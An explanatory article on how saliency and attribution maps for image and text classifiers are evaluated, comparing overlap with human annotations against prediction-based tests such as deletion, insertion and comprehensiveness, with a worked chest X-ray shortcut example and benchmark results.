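# Checking attribution maps against human annotations and against model predictions

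## What an attribution map claims and what it can be checked against

An attribution map is a set of scores, usually drawn as a coloured overlay, that shows how much each part of an input mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. The input may be an image, a sentence or a sound recording, and the parts may be pixels, larger regions or words. Researchers use these maps to find out why a model gave a particular answer and, in medicine, to see whether a diagnosis rests on the disease or on something else in the image. Dozens of methods exist for computing the maps, and they often produce different maps for the same output, so anyone who relies on a map needs a way to judge whether it is good. Two kinds of check are common. An annotation-based check compares the map with marks that people have made on the input. A prediction-based check compares it with the model's own outputs, usually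 by removing parts of the input and recording how the output changes.

The model is typically a classifier, which takes an input and returns a score for each class, such as 0.90 for "pneumonia". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the model as a function f that turns d input features into one number, the score for a chosen class, and the attribution as a list of d numbers, one per feature. A map therefore applies to a single input and, with most methods, a single class. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran a popular image classifier on a photograph of several sheep and found that it also detected a cow. Their map for "sheep" highlighted the white sheep, while their map for "cow" highlighted the only black one.

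### How researchers make the maps

Some maps are built from the attention weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models and many image models. These weights set how much each position in the input draws on every other. The simplest attention map for an image classifier shows the last layer's weights between a summary position and each patch of the image. Attention rollout combines the weights of all layers to approximate how information travels through the network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) points out that rollout lacks a theoretical justification and that neither map is specific to a class.

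Other methods use gradients, which measure how fast the score would change if some number inside the network changed slightly. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced for convolutional networks, is the best known. Such a network turns an image into a stack of coarse grids, each registering where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of grid Aₖ in the last convolutional layer, averages those gradients into one weight αₖ, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero so that only evidence for the class remains:

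map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The result is a rough heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, which software then stretches over the picture.

Removal methods leave the inside of the network alone and change the picture instead. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier was finding the object or just using its surroundings, so they slid a grey square across each image and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. With the face of a Pomeranian covered and its ball left visible, the top label became "tennis ball". This is an occlusion map. RISE covers many random parts of the image at once, runs the model on thousands of such copies or fewer, and averages the masks, weighting each by the score it produced. The value of a pixel λ is then

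S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ],

where I is the image, M a random mask and f the score. In words, it is the mean score over the masks that leave that pixel visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) contains the same reading, with the proviso that it ignores the smoothing step that leaves some of RISE's pixels half dimmed.

These procedures measure slightly different things, and Sarpong and Commey use a two-feature example to show how much that can matter. The score is f = x₁x₂, which equals 1 at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input, gives each feature one half if the reference is (0, 0), because each feature's gradient equals the other's value, which rises from 0 to 1 along the line. If the reference is (1, 0), only the second feature changes, so it gets all the credit. The model and the prediction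 are the same in both cases, and both calculations are correct. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They also cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Some disagreement between maps is therefore harmless. But a map can also be wrong about the model whichever sensible reference is used, and a check has to detect those errors.

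### Marks, reliance and the map itself

What people marked, what the model relied on, and what the attribution map shows are three different things. A radiologist who draws a box around a lesion records where the evidence of disease lies, and that box would be the same for any model. But models can differ in what they rely on, for example because they were trained on different images. The map is a researcher's estimate of what one particular model relied on.

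The literature has never quite agreed on what an attribution map estimates. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input were more relevant than others to the model's decision. On that reading, a map is wrong only if it misrepresents the model. Selvaraju and colleagues also expect a good visual explanation to "localize the target category in the image", which makes the map partly a claim about where the object is. The two demands coincide for a model that recognises cats by their ears and fur, but not for one that recognises them by the sofa they are sitting on.

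The annotation-based check compares the map directly with the annotators' marks, since both are regions of the same image and their overlap can be measured by counting pixels. The prediction-based check concerns what the model relies on, which nobody can observe directly. Every number in a network can be inspected, but there are a great many of them. The pneumonia classifier in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had 6,963,081 parameters. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a fully faithful explanation might have to be the entire description of the model, which for a deep network no one could read. Researchers therefore infer reliance from behaviour by altering part of the input, running the model again and looking at the new score.

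*Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (Xu, Plumbley and Wang, 2026), which uses "attention map" for any kind of heatmap, describes both checks. One assumes that the human annotations are correct and measures how well the map finds them. The other masks the highlighted regions and uses the network's response to judge the map. Researchers can use both. Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether Grad-CAM found annotated objects, and separately compared it with occlusion maps on 2,510 images, where the rank correlation was 0.254. The older methods they tried scored between 0.168 and 0.220, so they called Grad-CAM more faithful. The correlation is still weak, and the conclusion depends on accepting occlusion as the reference.

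### Faithfulness and plausibility

In Jacovi and Goldberg's standard terms, faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Overlap with human annotations is a common measure of plausibility because people tend to believe a map that highlights what they would have marked themselves.

An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of recidivism prediction, where a model predicts whether an offender will reoffend. A judge sees the prediction with an explanation and believes the explanation describes how the model reached it. If the explanation is sensible but false, the judge gives legal weight to reasons the model never used. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case, because an explanation that looked absurd would at least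 have made the judge suspicious.

They also invent a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users come to trust the answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. A map that helps people may therefore still be unfaithful.

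Poolpol and colleagues describe the same split in radiology. A heatmap may cover a lesion because of the image's structure or preprocessing, whether or not the model used the lesion. A faithful heatmap may be clinically useless because the model relies on a confounder, a feature that accompanies the disease in the data but isn't part of it. Their breast MRI classifier offers some evidence of this split. In the malignant case they display, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, but the methods differed substantially in how fast the model's confidence fell as patches were removed in order of rank. The comparison is loose because they judged the lesion maps by eye, while the removal scores average over all classes, including scans with no lesion. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, but they think this does not matter here because faithfulness concerns the model as trained,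 however badly it does the task.

Not every paper distinguishes faithfulness from localization, so readers have to check what a faithfulness score measures. *SL-CBM* (2026), a paper on image classifiers that predict through named concepts, uses "locality faithfulness" for an overlap score where annotation masks exist and for a masking test where they do not. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses separate terms, "faithfulness" for the match with a region's true contribution to the prediction and "localization" for the match with annotated structure.

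An attribution map reduces a large model to a few numbers and must lose something, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. A few months later they went further, calling the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). Their evidence comes from text classifiers in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had counted the selected words as a faithful explanation, since the predictor received nothing else. But the selector could choose the class itself and encode it in its selection, for instance by picking words near the start of the text for one class and near the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg gave a second network only the positions of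 the selected words. For one system, on film reviews, this network predicted the decision 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. They note that this does not prove that the predictor uses such a code, only that nothing rules it out. They redefine faithfulness as accurately attributing causality to the model, and also ask that the causal account match what viewers will infer from the explanation.

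### Two maps of one X-ray

An invented case, small enough to work by hand, makes the conflict concrete. Divide a chest X-ray into four regions: a lesion L, a hospital marker K, the ribs R and the background B. Each is either present (1) or greyed out (0). The marker is the small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to tell left from right, in a style that differs between hospitals. The model's score for disease is

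score = 0.05 + 0.15L + 0.70K,

which comes to 0.90 on the full image. Two methods produce two maps of this prediction, and radiologists have marked the lesion.

| Region | Weight in the formula | Map 1 | Map 2 | Radiologists' mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion (L) | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.2 | yes |
| Hospital marker (K) | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.7 | no |
| Ribs (R) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | no |
| Background (B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

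The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't what people think the task is about. Real models learn similar shortcuts. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They trained a network to identify the source hospital, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal token, among other things. They then built training sets that differed only in the balance of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the pneumonia model reached an AUC of 0.739 on new images from those hospitals. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one.) With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 because the model had learned to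 tell the hospitals apart, but it was only 0.641 on images from a third hospital system.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, provide better evidence about the marker. Their maps often highlighted the markers, so they swapped markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The predicted odds of disease moved with the marker, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

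The invented model is simpler than these in two ways. Its formula is a plain sum, so the marker adds 0.70 whether or not the lesion is visible, and the problem with x₁x₂ does not arise. Its shortcut is also confined to one region. By contrast, the network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify hospitals could recognize an NIH image with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of the 49 image subregions, so no box would isolate the cue.

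Neither map matches the formula exactly, since both give the ribs 0.1 and the formula has no term for ribs. Map 1 puts most of its weight on the area the radiologists marked, while Map 2 puts most on the term with the largest coefficient. A hospital deciding whether to buy this model would find Map 1 reassuring and Map 2 alarming, and in practice it would have no formula to check them against.

Some researchers judge attribution maps against human annotations because they think a map is meant for people and should lead them to the evidence an expert would accept. Others, including Petsiuk and colleagues, use the model's predictions as the standard because they think a map should show what drives the model's output, including any shortcuts. A third group trusts neither check until it has picked out the right map in a case with constructed ground truth, where the experimenter built the data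 or the model and so knows the answer beforehand.

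## The case for checking maps against human annotations

To score a map against annotations, a researcher picks the output to explain, obtains human marks for it, puts the map and the marks into a comparable form, and computes their overlap. Once the annotations exist, the check takes little work, and another laboratory can repeat it exactly. But each step involves a choice that can change which map scores highest.

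### How to score the overlap

A researcher must first choose which class the map should explain, and the choice matters most when the model is wrong. If a classifier mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the researcher could draw the map for "lorikeet", the label the model gave, but a human box around the bird marks a bee-eater. For this reason Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, computed overlap only on images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, likewise reported their main scores on true positives, so that the classifier's mistakes would not count against the maps. This leaves out the wrong answers, which are the ones users most need explained. Some of these have no region to annotate, as when a model reports a tumour in a healthy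 patient.

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembled eight image datasets and collected their annotations in different ways. Five annotators drew the regions they considered relevant for telling men from women and natural scenes from urban ones. Up to four radiologists had marked each lung scan, and the benchmark keeps the volume that at least half of them agreed on. For pets and everyday objects, the benchmark uses the outline of the animal or object as a stand-in for what a person would point to.

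An annotation is usually a yes-or-no mask, while a map has graded scores, and the common measures deal with this mismatch in different ways:

- The pointing game counts a hit if the highest-scoring point of the map lies inside the annotation. The hit rate is the share of images with a hit.
- Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a mask B by keeping everything above a threshold. With A as the annotation, the score is |B ∩ A| / |B ∪ A|, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions.
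- Relevance mass is the share of the map's total score that falls inside the annotation. It needs no threshold.
- Rank accuracy takes as many of the map's top pixels as the annotation contains and gives the fraction of them that lie inside it.

For text, the parts are words or the word fragments called tokens. If an annotator marks four words of a film review as showing that it is negative, and three of those words are among the map's top five, the token-level precision is 3/5 and the recall is 3/4.

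The two maps of the invented X-ray model can serve as a test. Map 1 put the most weight on the lesion, and Map 2 on the hospital marker, which the model mostly relied on. If the four regions are equal in size, the maps score as follows against the radiologists' mark.

| Score against the marked lesion | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance mass | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Pointing game | hit | miss |
| Rank accuracy | 1 | 0 |
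| IoU, threshold 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| IoU, threshold 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Map 1 scores better on every measure except the last, although it has the model's two main terms the wrong way round. At a threshold of 0.15, both maps keep the lesion and the marker, so they tie. Nguyen and colleagues searched for the threshold that gave the best localization and chose 0.05. Saporta and colleagues set the threshold with an automatic rule, then repeated the analysis with the threshold that worked best on separate images, and got similar results.

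Relevance mass has a different weakness: it grows with the size of the annotation. The lesion covers a quarter of the X-ray, so a map that spreads its score evenly over the image gets 0.25, and Map 2's 0.2 is worse than that. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the share of the map inside a region by the share of the image that the region covers. An even spread then scores 1, Map 1 scores 2.8 and Map 2 scores 0.8.

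The measures also disagree on real images. In one X-ray from Saporta and colleagues, the map's outline of fluid around the lung had an IoU of only 0.078 with the radiologists' outline, yet the map's brightest point was a hit. In the men-and-women dataset of Zhang and colleagues, Integrated Gradients had the highest IoU of six methods (0.344) and the lowest hit rate (0.214) on the same network. The choice of measure seems to matter less for comparing models. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan) scored 195 image classifiers with both IoU and the pointing game, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.902.

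### Three reasons to trust overlap

Because people are the ones who read attribution maps, perhaps human annotations should be the standard for judging them. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) defend the strongest form of this view in *There is More to Attention*. In the main text they call plausibility as important as faithfulness, but in the supplement they argue that plausibility metrics "should take precedence over alternative evaluation criteria", because these metrics directly assess whether humans can interpret a map and still give some insight into how the model decides. They compare maps with records of where people looked, or pointed a mouse, while viewing the same images.

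One paper proposes a method that keeps only the unusually strong attention weights in a vision transformer, and compares it with others, including AttnLRP, which passes the class score backwards through the network. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the class-specific version of the new method had a correlation of 0.489 with human gaze, against 0.417 for AttnLRP. On 1,000 everyday scenes, the deletion test and agreement with people favoured different methods. AttnLRP had the best deletion result (0.312 against 0.321, where lower is better), but it scored slightly below zero on one measure of agreement with the places people pointed to, while the new method scored 0.248. Anyone who puts plausibility first would choose the new method without looking at the deletion scores. That choice matters little in this case, because the deletion gap is much smaller than the variation between images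 and several other removal scores also favoured the new method.

The weak part of the argument is the claim that plausibility still tells us about the model. Gaze records and the boxes radiologists draw are the same for every model, so a map's agreement with them is informative about the model only if the model tends to use what people look at.

A second argument is meant to supply that premise. A classifier that recognises sheep in thousands of new photographs must be using something that is present wherever sheep are, probably the sheep themselves. If a map of such a classifier highlights the sky, the map is more likely to be wrong than the classifier. Some evidence supports this. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located disease better when the model was more confident. Chapagai and colleagues found that, on X-rays from Stanford, the peak of Grad-CAM fell inside the radiologists'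 outline for 68.7% of the findings that their convolutional network had detected, compared with 54.1% of all outlined findings. We would expect this difference if the correct detections were based on the disease. With their vision transformer, the percentage was lower for detected findings (15.1%) than for all outlined findings (36.8%), though they consider Grad-CAM a poor method for that model.

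A classifier can be highly accurate even when its attribution map peaks outside the region people would mark. Bang and colleagues trained three smile classifiers on the same balanced set of faces, and each reached 92% or 93% accuracy. The map peaked on the mouth in 84% of images for the first classifier, 0.2% for the second and 39% for the third. The second classifier's maps mostly peaked on the nose. A fourth classifier, trained on data in which smiling was correlated with black hair, was 93.6% accurate on test images with the same bias, but its map never peaked on the mouth. Its accuracy fell to 66.2% on a balanced test set. The premise that an accurate model relies on the region people would mark is therefore safest for a model that has done well on images from other sources, and much weaker for one that has only passed a test drawn from its own training source.

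Bang and colleagues use overlap to judge models, largely trusting the maps. In another experiment, they added a coloured square to images of handwritten digits. They trained one network with colours that indicated the digit and another with random colours. Both scored above 98% on test images where the colour matched the digit. The map peaked on the digit in 69.9% of images for the network trained with random colours, but in only 4.8% for the other. Annotations have a practical advantage here because a mask of the digit was enough to show that something was wrong, without anyone having to guess beforehand that the shortcut was a coloured square.

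The third argument, and probably the best, is that the map and the annotations are independent. Saporta and colleagues point out that classifiers of this kind are trained only on labels for whole images, without boxes or outlines. Grad-CAM uses only the classifier and the image. If its maps still highlight the lesion in case after case, this is unlikely to be a coincidence, and a good explanation is that the classifier uses the lesion.

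But maps and annotations can also agree simply because both favour the same positions. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a blob at the image centre will overlap with many annotations even though it contains no information about the model. Ayyar and colleagues therefore include such a blob among their controls, but they report it only for removal tests and not for the comparison with human gaze, where it would have been at least as useful. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) handled the problem more carefully in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*. They tracked the eyes of five radiologists reading chest X-rays and used "shuffled" metrics, which do not reward a map for merely matching the places where radiologists usually look. On one of these metrics, the maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as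 other radiologists' gaze did. This is decent evidence of agreement beyond position, though the comparison did not distinguish between diseases.

### What the benchmarks found

Zhang and colleagues trained two standard convolutional networks on each of their eight datasets and compared six methods for making attribution maps. The results for Grad-CAM and RISE on ResNet-18, the smaller network, illustrate the range.

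| Task | Grad-CAM: IoU | Grad-CAM: hit rate | RISE: IoU | RISE: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Natural or urban scene | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Lung nodule | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Pancreatic tumour | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Prohibited item in luggage | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Pet breed | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Action | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
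| Everyday object | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

RISE has the higher IoU on all eight tasks and the higher hit rate on six. On both medical tasks, however, the peak of either map misses the annotated region in about three images out of four. The figures for everyday objects are strange, because a map whose overlap with the object is half of their combined area should have its brightest point inside the object more often than one time in four or five. Small differences elsewhere in the table are therefore weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues also include no centre blob or random map as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of an IoU of 0.50 comes from where the objects sit in the frame.

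Saporta and colleagues compared attribution maps with radiologists at locating findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and these outlines were the standard for scoring both the maps and a separate group of radiologists, who outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each. The study tested seven map-making methods, averaging over 30 trained networks for each combination of method and network type. Grad-CAM did best overall, but it was significantly worse than the radiologists on five of the ten findings by IoU and on seven by hit rate. In the preprint, its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists', and 65.9% lower for lung lesions. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or occurred in several places.

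The most puzzling result was for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The model detected them with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's peak fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Either the model was using something else that accompanies the devices, or Grad-CAM failed to show what the model was using. Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether poor localization comes from the model or from Grad-CAM.

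Newer models still score below radiologists. Chapagai and colleagues took 520 findings from the same Stanford X-rays and tested two models trained on images from the NIH. The hit rate was 0.575 for the convolutional network and 0.381 for the vision transformer, against 0.888 for radiologists. On X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, the models' hit rates were lower, at 0.327 and 0.224. *XBench* (2025) extends this type of comparison to seven models that learn from X-rays or photographs paired with text.

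### What the annotations leave out

The radiologists' figure of 0.888 means that in about one case in nine, the point a radiologist considered most representative of a finding lay outside the outline other radiologists had drawn of it. In the preprint by Saporta and colleagues, Grad-CAM had significantly better IoU than the benchmark radiologists on two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. This is probably because the edges are hazy and radiologists draw them differently, not because a coarse heatmap is better than a radiologist at finding consolidation. A sensible ceiling for a map is therefore the agreement between annotators, which may be far below 1.

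Annotation masks can record disagreement between annotators. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked ten people to mark the parts of each image that best represented the object, then weighted every pixel by how many had chosen it. For animals, people tended to choose the face, whereas an ordinary outline gives the face and the tail the same weight. On 100 pictures of cats and dogs, Grad-CAM's scores against the weighted masks correlated strongly with its scores against outlines (0.896), but the two were not interchangeable.

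An outline shows where something is but not which part of it identifies it, and averaging over annotators doesn't fix this deeper problem. *MedicalPatchNet*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier, gives the example of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Radiologists outline the whole heart, while maps typically highlight only the edges that best distinguish a large heart from a normal one. Both are reasonable, but if those edges make up a fifth of the outlined area and the map highlights nothing else, its IoU is 0.2, even though its relevance mass is a perfect 1.

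Such a map scores better in the pointing game, but the game favours large targets. The convolutional network of Chapagai and colleagues had a hit rate of 0.964 for enlarged hearts in the NIH data and 0.053 for pleural thickening, a change in the thin lining of the lung, in the Hanoi data. Some of that difference surely comes from the size of the target. Some tasks also have no single correct annotation. Bang and colleagues note that a person can recognise a smile from the cheeks or eyes as well as the mouth, so a low score against a mask of the mouth may mean only that the annotator and the model relied on different, equally good cues.

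### Whether overlap predicts usefulness

If maps are for people, it might not matter that annotations are rough, as long as maps that overlap more with them also help people more. Researchers can test whether they do.

The easiest test is to ask people what they think of the maps. Mohseni and colleagues had 200 people rate Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated moderately with the maps' overlap with a graded mask from ten annotators (0.428) and weakly with their overlap with a plain outline (0.268), so the graded mask is evidently the better guide to what people like. But the raters were lenient, and none gave a map fewer than 3 points, even when it scored very badly against both masks. They also cared more about missing parts of the animal than about highlighted background. This matters because a faithful map often highlights background when the model relies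 on a shortcut, and people who disregard that highlighting will miss the shortcut.

Nguyen and colleagues measured people's performance rather than their opinions. They showed 320 lay participants an image, the classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Most participants also saw a visual aid. The aids were Grad-CAM; Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the class its highest score; a heatmap from a separate program that highlights the most conspicuous object without using the classifier; and three similar training images from the predicted class. About half the participants judged everyday categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the rest judged dog breeds. The images included many hard cases and some that the researchers had altered to make the classifier mislabel them.

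| What participants saw besides the image and label | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and conspicuous-object heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three heatmaps were not statistically significant. On dog breeds, people shown Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than people with no visual aid. Heatmaps appeared more helpful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest to match ordinary ImageNet photographs. Participants with heatmaps then reached up to 88.8% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for those with confidence alone and 80.8% for the classifier without a human. But one of the heatmaps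 that helped ignored the classifier, so at least part of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object, which doesn't require explaining the model.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared these results with three overlap scores, including the pointing game and IoU, and found that all three correlated poorly with how well people and the classifier did together. This is partly to be expected, because the overlap scores came only from correctly labelled images, while participants had to spot the wrongly labelled ones. Still, the finding weakens the case for choosing a map by its overlap score to help users catch mistakes.

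Chapagai and colleagues tested the same idea on a much larger scale, without human readers. Over 303,768 decisions per model, they checked whether a map concentrated on the chest was a sign that the model was right. This measure is coarser than overlap with a radiologist's outline, because a map can fall on the chest and miss the lesion. But it is about the only version a hospital could run on new patients, since a hospital that already had outlines of each lesion would not need the model. Among findings that the convolutional network reported at its training hospital, concentration on the chest separated right from wrong no better than chance (an AUC of 0.484), while the model's own confidence had an AUC of 0.646. At the Hanoi hospitals, concentration carried some information (0.618), but confidence was again better (0.685). Adding the maps to a confidence-based error detector set up at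 the training hospital never raised its AUC by more than 0.011 at any site, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether maps help people learn how a model behaves, a different use from catching errors. In experiments with 1,150 participants, people studied images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, a map. They then predicted the model's answers on new images. Colin and colleagues hid the maps at this stage because a map can give the answer away. They contrast their design with that of *HIVE* (2022), in which participants saw four predictions, each with its explanation, and chose the correct one. That task measures whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong, but not whether people have learned a rule they can apply elsewhere.

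The results depended heavily on the task. One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After three rounds of training, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted its answers 84.1% of the time, against 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. For a model that classified leaves, maps helped a little. For a set of ImageNet pictures, half of which the model had got wrong, no method helped. On two of the three tasks, participants given a heatmap made without using the model did slightly worse than those given no map.

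The husky result is a problem for annotation-based checks. People learned from the maps that the model was relying on the snow, and a map that shows this well would score close to zero against an outline of the animal. But Colin and colleagues also found that none of the faithfulness scores they tried, which are computed from the model's own outputs, predicted when a method would help people. Measures of a map's visual complexity were better predictors.

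## The case for checking maps against the model's predictions

Supporters of prediction-based checks conclude from cases like the husky classifier that maps shouldn't be judged against an outline of the animal. An attribution map describes a model, so it has to be tested against the model's behaviour. If a map ranks the snow first, covering the snow should change the output more than covering anything else of the same size. A map that meets this condition passes, even if a person would recognise the dog by other features.

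Petsiuk and colleagues make the argument with a picture of a car on a road, which a classifier may label "car" partly because of the road. If maps are scored against a box around the car, a map that correctly highlights the road loses marks for any road outside the box. They add that a test without annotators avoids human bias and saves a lot of work.

Outlines can mislead even when the model uses the object, as with enlarged hearts. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 3. A map that highlights the whole digit explains little, because an 8 contains much the same strokes. Highlighting the middle bar and the gap on the left shows what distinguishes a 3 from other digits.

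For some uses, the law already requires an explanation of what the model relied on. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses the notices that US lenders must send when they turn down an applicant. These notices must give the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to be factors the lender actually considered or scored. The notices are meant partly to discourage discrimination. A notice that listed sensible financial reasons when the model had relied on a protected characteristic would defeat that purpose, even if an expert found it convincing.

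It seems right that a map offered to explain a prediction should describe the model accurately. But checking the map against the model's predictions also assumes that covering part of an input reveals what the model relied on. That is less certain, because an image with grey holes may be unlike anything in the training data.

### Deletion and insertion, step by step

The best-known prediction-based checks are the deletion and insertion tests of Petsiuk and colleagues. The deletion test has five steps:

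1. Rank the parts of the input by their scores in the map.
2. Remove the highest-ranked part, for example by painting it grey.
3. Run the same model on the altered input and record its score for the class that the map explains.
4. Remove the next part and run the model again, and continue until nothing is left.
5. Plot the score against the fraction removed and compute the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the score fell early, when only the top-ranked parts had been removed. With four regions, the mean of the five recorded scores is a simple substitute for the area. The test goes as follows for the invented X-ray model, whose score is 0.05 + 0.15L + 0.70K.

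| Step | Map 1 removes | Score | Map 2 removes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | 0.90 | nothing | 0.90 |
| 1 | lesion | 0.75 | hospital marker | 0.20 |
| 2 | hospital marker | 0.05 | lesion | 0.05 |
| 3 | ribs | 0.05 | ribs | 0.05 |
| 4 | background | 0.05 | background | 0.05 |
| Mean | | 0.36 | | 0.25 |

A lower mean is better, so Map 2 ranks above Map 1. This reverses the ranking from the radiologists' annotations, where Map 1 scored better on every overlap measure but one. No map of this prediction could score better than Map 2, because no order of removal gives a mean below 0.25.

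The insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred input, puts the parts back in order of rank, and rates a map higher if the score rises early. Map 1 gives scores of 0.05, 0.20, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.59. Map 2 gives 0.05, 0.75, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.70, so it again does better. Insertion adds no information for this model because its formula is a plain sum, which makes a map's deletion and insertion means always sum to 0.95. This need not hold for real networks, which are more complex.

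With real images, the researcher has to choose what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred copy of the image, because on a plain canvas the classifier might label an oval patch of revealed pixels as a balloon.

They then compared RISE, their own method, with three others on ImageNet photographs. With the network ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the image, scored 0.122 and 0.694. RISE did best on both tests, but the differences in deletion are small, and the comparison includes no random map or centre blob to show how low a map could score without using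 information from the network. RISE also makes its maps by masking images, so the result could be criticised as circular.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, so researchers who report only one of the tests may unintentionally favour one kind of map. The paper argues for deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts far from it. Xu and colleagues also prefer deletion, because in earlier work on speaker recognition the deletion curves of three methods were clearly separated, while their insertion curves nearly overlapped.

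Xu and colleagues found a further problem in the later steps of the deletion test. Most maps give the great majority of pixels a value near zero, so the test removes those pixels in a practically random order, yet these steps still count towards the area. Their modified test leaves out pixels with a value below 0.2 and gives more weight to early drops. Other researchers stop the test sooner. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that use only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Two papers that both report "deletion" may therefore have measured rather different things.

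### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

With text, the parts to remove are words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven text datasets with human annotations and proposed two measures of faithfulness to go with them. Let s(x) be the model's score on input x for the class it predicts, and let R be the set of words that an explanation marks as important. Then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

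sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means removing the marked words weakened the prediction. Low sufficiency is also good, despite its name, because it means the marked words alone nearly reproduce the original score. Either measure can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the words that supposedly explained its answer.

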